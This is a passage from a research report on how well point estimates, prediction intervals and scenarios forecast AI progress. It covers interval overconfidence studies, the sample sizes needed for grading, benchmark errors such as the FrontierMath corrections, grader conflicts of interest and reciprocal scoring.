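The wording of the question matters more. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) compared two ways of asking for an 80% interval. Some people gave the whole interval at once. Others separately gave a number with a 90% chance of being below the true value and a number with a 90% chance of being above it. The two requests are mathematically equivalent. But according to an essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, the intervals contained the truth 39% of the time with the single question and 57% with the separate ones. Asking separately for a middle value also widens the intervals.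 Separate questions may help because each one makes people search their memory again.

Soll and Klayman concluded that intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. If we assume that forecast errors follow a bell curve, we can estimate how much this worsens CRPS. An 80% interval at 40% of the correct width would then contain 39% of outcomes, which matches their single-question result. The 57% result corresponds to intervals at about 62% of the correct width.

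| Forecast | Share of outcomes in the 80% interval | Expected CRPS, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | None | 0.80 |
| Whole interval at once | 39% | 0.63 |
| Separate low and high values | 57% | 0.59 |
| Correct width | 80% | 0.56 |

Even the overconfident range scores about 21% better than its midpoint, compared with 29% for a range of the correct width. Asking separate questions closes about half of that gap with almost no extra effort. LEAP already collects low, middle and high values, though for a 50% interval.

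Asking people for full distributions doesn't remove overconfidence. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which people spread probability over bins for quantities such as the commuting time of a random worker in Philadelphia. They had a fairly good sense of how much commutes vary, but they didn't widen their distributions to allow for being wrong about the typical commute, even though they knew their knowledge was incomplete. Someone forecasting AI progress might make the same mistake by allowing for ups and downs around a trend but not for having the wrong doubling time.

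Soll and colleagues also cite evidence that asking forecasters to assign probabilities to bins gives better-calibrated distributions than asking them for a single interval. This works only if the software lets forecasters enter the distribution they believe, and Hypermind's sometimes didn't.

### Why readers and forecasters like narrow ranges

Forecasters may give narrow ranges because readers prefer them. In three studies for *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked people to rank estimates of varying precision. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Respondents learned that the answer was 159, then compared the estimates "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". About 90% preferred the narrow estimate, although only the wide one contained the answer.

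This preference is reasonable by the interval score, on which lower is better. If both estimates are 80% intervals, the narrow one scores 10 + 10 × 9 = 100 and the wide one scores 250. If both are 90% intervals, the narrow one still scores better, at 190 to 250. The wide estimate scores better only above about 92% confidence. The respondents still considered accuracy, but they accepted a miss of nine countries in return for a range one twenty-fifth as wide.

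But the same preference gives forecasters a reason to overstate their precision. Yaniv and Foster point out that an audience can immediately judge how informative a range is, but can judge its accuracy only later. A forecaster who gives a precise answer about AI in 2030 may get years of attention before anyone can check whether it was right.

Mandelkern uses this trade-off to argue that narrow intervals can be a sensible response to a request for useful information, rather than proof of irrational overconfidence. Mandelkern also notes that people often underestimate how many of their individual answers to easy questions are right, but almost never show too little confidence when they give intervals. Part of the problem may therefore be how people understand the request. Whatever the reason for a narrow range, planners will rely on it too heavily if it is labelled "90%" but contains only half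 of the outcomes.

### When scenario exercises help

Supporters of scenarios usually value them as a way to prepare. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) cites the futurist Herman Kahn, who thought scenarios provide "ersatz experience" of situations with no clear precedent, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons. This argument is plausible, but it isn't experimental evidence that scenarios improve decisions.

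Tetlock found one clear benefit of scenario exercises. People tend to remember their past forecasts as more accurate than they were, and exercises about conditions that had existed at the time partly corrected this bias in both foxes and hedgehogs. Exercises about alternative histories, however, again produced probabilities that added up to far more than 100%.

Better evidence comes from the IARPA tournament that produced the superforecasters. Collins explains in *Better forecasting* that the tournament's forecasters received less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. He calls the training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgement. The scenario version taught them to question assumptions, identify the main drivers of events and consider best and worst cases. It also taught them to make their probabilities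 add up to 100%, which addresses the error Tetlock had found.

The tournament forecasters answered real questions about world events, so this evidence is closer to practical forecasting than a test on artificial sales data. But the training combined several techniques, and all the forecasters gave probabilities. The evidence supports using scenarios as a step towards a probability forecast more than publishing them in place of one.

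Who writes the scenarios may also matter. Goodwin and colleagues cite research in which people who generated their own scenarios became less overconfident. They suggest that organisations could assign the optimistic and pessimistic cases to separate groups, so that neither gets ignored. Their own experiment didn't test this.

### How far this applies to AI experts

Technical knowledge doesn't seem to stop people from giving ranges that are too narrow. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv's *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (a later paper with the same main title as Soll and Klayman's) compared IT professionals with UC San Diego students on questions about the IT industry and the university. Each group's ranges had midpoints closer to the truth in its own area of expertise, but the ranges were also narrower there. The two effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

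The experts' forecasts could still have been better than the novices', even with equal coverage. If an expert's errors and interval widths are both half a novice's, the two have the same coverage but the expert's CRPS is half as large. AI experts could likewise be worth listening to even if their ranges are too narrow.

Ranges may be too narrow less often in AI forecasts than in general-knowledge experiments. In the AI Digest survey, 77% of the 80% intervals contained the result, far more than in Soll and Klayman's experiment. Selection and luck may explain part of the difference.

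Tetlock's results are a more specific warning for AI, because most AI scenarios describe dramatic change and are written by specialists. Working through such scenarios would probably raise specialists' probabilities of dramatic change, but the effect on accuracy is unclear. Forecasters have often underestimated AI benchmark scores, so an exercise that raised their probabilities of rapid progress might have improved those forecasts by accident. It would make forecasts about jobs or economic growth less accurate if those change slowly.

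Requiring the probabilities to add up to 100% doesn't remove every bias. If a vivid description makes rapid progress seem twice as likely as it should, the extra probability will come from the other scenarios.

None of these experiments on scenarios or interval width asked about AI progress. The closest controlled test is in the AI Impacts surveys, which randomly assigned respondents to give either years or probabilities, but no group gave only a point estimate or worked through scenarios. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a 2025 paper by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues listed in Tetlock's October 2025 CV, also studied AI forecasts, but it examined whether debate between people who disagree changes their minds.

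## Statistical and practical limits of the comparison

An experiment could answer much of what the evidence so far leaves open. Researchers would have AI experts answer the same questions, several years ahead, with single numbers, prediction intervals and scenarios, then score all the answers by rules set in advance. A search found no such study.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closest to allowing a direct comparison of point estimates and scenario ranges. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public gave median forecasts of the US economy in 2030 and 2050. They also gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, a forecast for each scenario and, on some questions, an 80% interval. After 2030, an analyst could score one person's median, interval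 and weighted scenarios against the same outcome.

That comparison would have several weaknesses. The questions concern growth, employment and inequality, not AI capability. Participants gave intervals only for their overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so the analyst would have to guess the spread for the other two scenarios. The researchers also contacted people whose scenario forecasts contradicted their overall forecast and let them revise. This makes the data more coherent but removes some of the differences between formats that an experiment would measure. The prizes were for good explanations rather than accurate forecasts.

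The outcomes may not distinguish between the scenarios either. The median economist expected annual growth of 2.5% over the five years to 2030, or 3.3% if AI progress is rapid. The 80% interval for the rapid case runs from 1.2% to 5.5%, so actual growth of 3% would fit both forecasts.

### How many outcomes a fair test needs

Suppose a group's 80% intervals really contain only 60% of outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a grader needs about 36 independent outcomes:

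n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 36

If the true coverage is 70%, the number rises to about 137. If it is 40%, about nine are enough.

Showing that a range beats its own midpoint takes fewer outcomes than checking its coverage. The grader needs roughly 7.8 × (s/d)² outcomes, where d is the average advantage in CRPS and s is the standard deviation of that advantage across questions. For a correct bell curve against its median, s and d are about equal, so eight to ten outcomes are enough. But when different people make the two forecasts, they also disagree about the centre, which makes s larger. If s is three times d, the grader needs about 70 outcomes.

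All of these numbers assume independent outcomes. If the errors of every pair of outcomes have correlation r, an average over n outcomes is only as informative as an average over this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Outcomes | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 36 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

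As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. With r = 0.3, it never exceeds 3.3, however many benchmarks the grader adds. It can reach 36 only if r is below about 0.03.

The formula applies directly to average errors. For coverage, r has to be the correlation between hits, which is usually lower than the correlation between errors. If bell-curve errors have a correlation of 0.3, the hits of calibrated 80% intervals have a correlation of only about 0.06, and the effective number can approach 17, still less than half of 36. The 0.3 is only an illustration, because estimating the correlation would take a long record. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

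### Why one advance moves many benchmarks

Scores on different AI benchmarks are probably highly correlated, because developers build general models and run each one on many tests. A better training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use within a few months.

In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and checked how well the curves predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: a general capabilities index, the METR time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models seem to have caused all three accelerations. A forecaster who failed to foresee reasoning models would probably have been too low on all three measures because of that one mistake.

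Questions about chip prices, regulation or household robots would add more information than one about another mathematics benchmark, since they depend partly on other causes. Waiting also helps, but slowly, because the ten years from 2016 to 2026 contain only three non-overlapping three-year periods.

### Problems of measurement

Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so many three-year forecasts will run into the ceiling.

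Benchmarks can also contain more errors than anyone realised when the forecasts were made. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that all scores rose while the models' ranking stayed broadly similar.

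Faulty test problems can change how accurate earlier forecasts look. The AI Digest survey's median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 was very close to the actual best score of 40.7%. But suppose a third of the problems were faulty, the best model got none of those right, and it would have solved corrected versions as often as the rest. It would then have scored about 61% on a corrected test, and the forecast would have been about 21 points too low.

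LEAP's forecast for the start of 2028, the panel's clearest miss, could become a hit if the organisers use the original problems, as its rules require. The 94% score from September 2026 almost certainly comes from the corrected set. Fatal errors in a third of the original problems could limit even a perfect model to about 67%, which is inside the median expert's range of 38% to 70%.

Testing rules can also change between a forecast and its resolution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that on 13 November 2025 the organization raised its limit on the text a model could process per problem tenfold, because models were increasingly hitting it. The survey's respondents had answered the FrontierMath question under the old limit, and the question resolved seven weeks after the change.

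Scores also depend on who runs the test. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI announced two scores for o3-mini, one at most 10% and the other at least 25%. Epoch AI's test gave 11%. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI's higher results could come from better supporting software, more computing power or a different subset of the problems.

Some of the best models have no score when a question resolves. When Epoch AI released corrected FrontierMath results for a selection of models, those for Claude Fable 5 and the GPT Pro models were still pending. Technical failures can also lower scores. Epoch AI marked 10 of Gemini 3 Pro's 290 answers wrong because the connection to the model kept failing, which may have lowered its score by up to three percentage points.

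Even with a perfect test, results depend partly on luck in when models are released. Google, for example, announced Minerva on the last eligible day of the Hypermind contest. If the METR time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model that arrives one month after the deadline instead of just before it can change the result by about 20%. Organisers could reduce the effect of luck by grading the same forecast on several dates.

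### Which questions get asked, resolved and graded

Organisers tend to choose benchmarks on which models still have plenty of room to improve. Forecasts on these benchmarks are often too low, but forecasts on other questions can be too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters greatly overestimated how much language models would help people complete three core laboratory tasks in a randomised trial. For the group that could use language models, the median forecast was that 27% would complete the tasks, and 5% did. For the group with only the internet, the median forecast was 12% and the result was 7%.

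Surprising results also attract more attention than ordinary ones. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a forecasting anomaly because methods that work in other fields seem to fail there. One of his examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. That forecast missed badly, but to judge the forecasters, a grader needs to check all the events they considered that unlikely, including the ones nobody wrote about.

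Early results can exaggerate forecasters' caution, and they probably do for the AI Impacts milestones and LEAP. Suppose forecasts for 100 milestones are perfectly calibrated, and each milestone has a median of ten years and the same chance of arriving in every year until it does. After three years, about 19 milestones will have arrived, all before their median dates. Someone who looked only at those 19 would conclude that the forecasters were always too cautious.

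The same bias affects prediction intervals. Each milestone's 80% interval begins after about a year and a half, when the milestone has a 10% chance of having arrived. Of the 19 early arrivals, about ten came before that, so only nine fell inside their intervals. Coverage therefore appears to be 47%, although the intervals are perfectly calibrated. Grading all 100 milestones at the three-year mark, using the probability that each would have arrived by then, removes the bias. In this example, 19 milestones had arrived by then, as the forecasters expected.

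Graders often have a stake in the result. Epoch AI produced *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* jointly with the two organisations that ran the survey. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, and LEAP will settle its scenario question by a vote of its own panel. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and xAI paid for Epoch AI's test of Grok 4, though Epoch AI says it kept full editorial independence. None of this proves bias, but many of the grading decisions described above required judgement. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

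### One definition, several readings

Forecasters may also understand the same question differently. In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. The question was whether "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

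Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Measuring the growth between two models requires estimating how much more computing power the old algorithms would have needed to match the new model, given about three months to adapt them. No single benchmark can fairly compare a very weak model with a very strong one, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who judge the models' relative economic value.

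The experts gave a threefold acceleration a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. Both groups then considered what would follow, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. Their written reasons show that they were imagining different scenarios, since the experts generally assumed that the acceleration implied AGI, while the superforecasters were split on this.

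Suppose two forecasters agree that such a change in energy use has a 40% chance with AGI and a 1% chance without it. One assumes that the acceleration implies AGI and answers 40%. The other thinks AGI has only a 30% chance in that case and answers about 13%. Their answers differ only because they disagree about what the acceleration implies. In the pilot, this kind of disagreement explains at most part of the gap, because many superforecasters also doubted that AGI would have such effects.

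The forecasters weren't answering the same question, so wider ranges wouldn't have solved this problem. A scenario might have helped by describing what AI could do in the accelerated world. That solution has limits, though, since readers of LEAP's scenarios disagreed about whether AI had already reached the slow scenario.

Others who quote the results leave out some of this detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the two medians and adds that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. The superforecasters' estimates did rise to 18%, but the experts' median rose only from 20% to 20.5%. METR itself warns that some of the combined figures are fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

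### Questions that resolve late or never

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 in time to reward the forecaster, or score a forecast at all if it is for a scenario that never happens. Yet the answers to such questions can depend heavily on how they are asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which different ways of asking changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by almost six orders of magnitude. Without an outcome, researchers can't tell which way of asking gave the more accurate estimates.

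In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with good records into two separate teams and paying each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. The XPT used a version of this method for its long-range questions.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with one another may settle on an answer that takes no research. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who each win a prize if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all answer zero without doing any research, or all answer 500 million after careful modelling, and win the same prize. Karger and colleagues show that the forecasters will choose the careful answer if they all know that at least one of them will do the work, and if careful work leads them all to the same answer. The second condition is doubtful for AI,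 since experts and superforecasters in the XPT debated AI risk for months without converging.

In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method by asking 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned people to three groups and promised them prizes for accuracy, for agreement with a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. The median forecasts of the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the lottery group's.

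When the researchers scored all five percentiles that people gave, the agreement group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. But the researchers scored each percentile by its squared distance from the outcome, which rewards narrow distributions, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the same number five times. So the result doesn't show whether paying for agreement makes ranges better or worse calibrated.

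A second study shows that forecasters can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. In August 2020, two teams of skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. They ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, while the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

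Paying for agreement can't correct a mistake that both teams make, and it can discourage individuals from correcting it. A forecaster who believes a benchmark score will reach 60% but expects the other team's median to be 15% earns the most by answering 15%. Similarly, a forecaster who knows that most people's intervals are too narrow earns more by giving a narrow one too. In the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a follow-up survey admitted sometimes reporting something other than their true belief.

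Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually share whatever information one member has. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For an AI company's secret results, each person's chance may be closer to 1%, which would raise the chance that nobody finds the fact to about 61%.

The method is still useful for encouraging effort and for checking whether skilled people independently reach similar conclusions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose it in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for judging which questions and explanations are most informative. They argue that the work would be worthwhile even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead.

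Researchers can also test conditional forecasts in a simulated world that they can rerun. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it out many times to see what would have happened under each condition. The same set-up could compare point estimates, ranges and scenarios over hundreds of games, though skill at forecasting a game with fixed rules may not carry over to AI progress.
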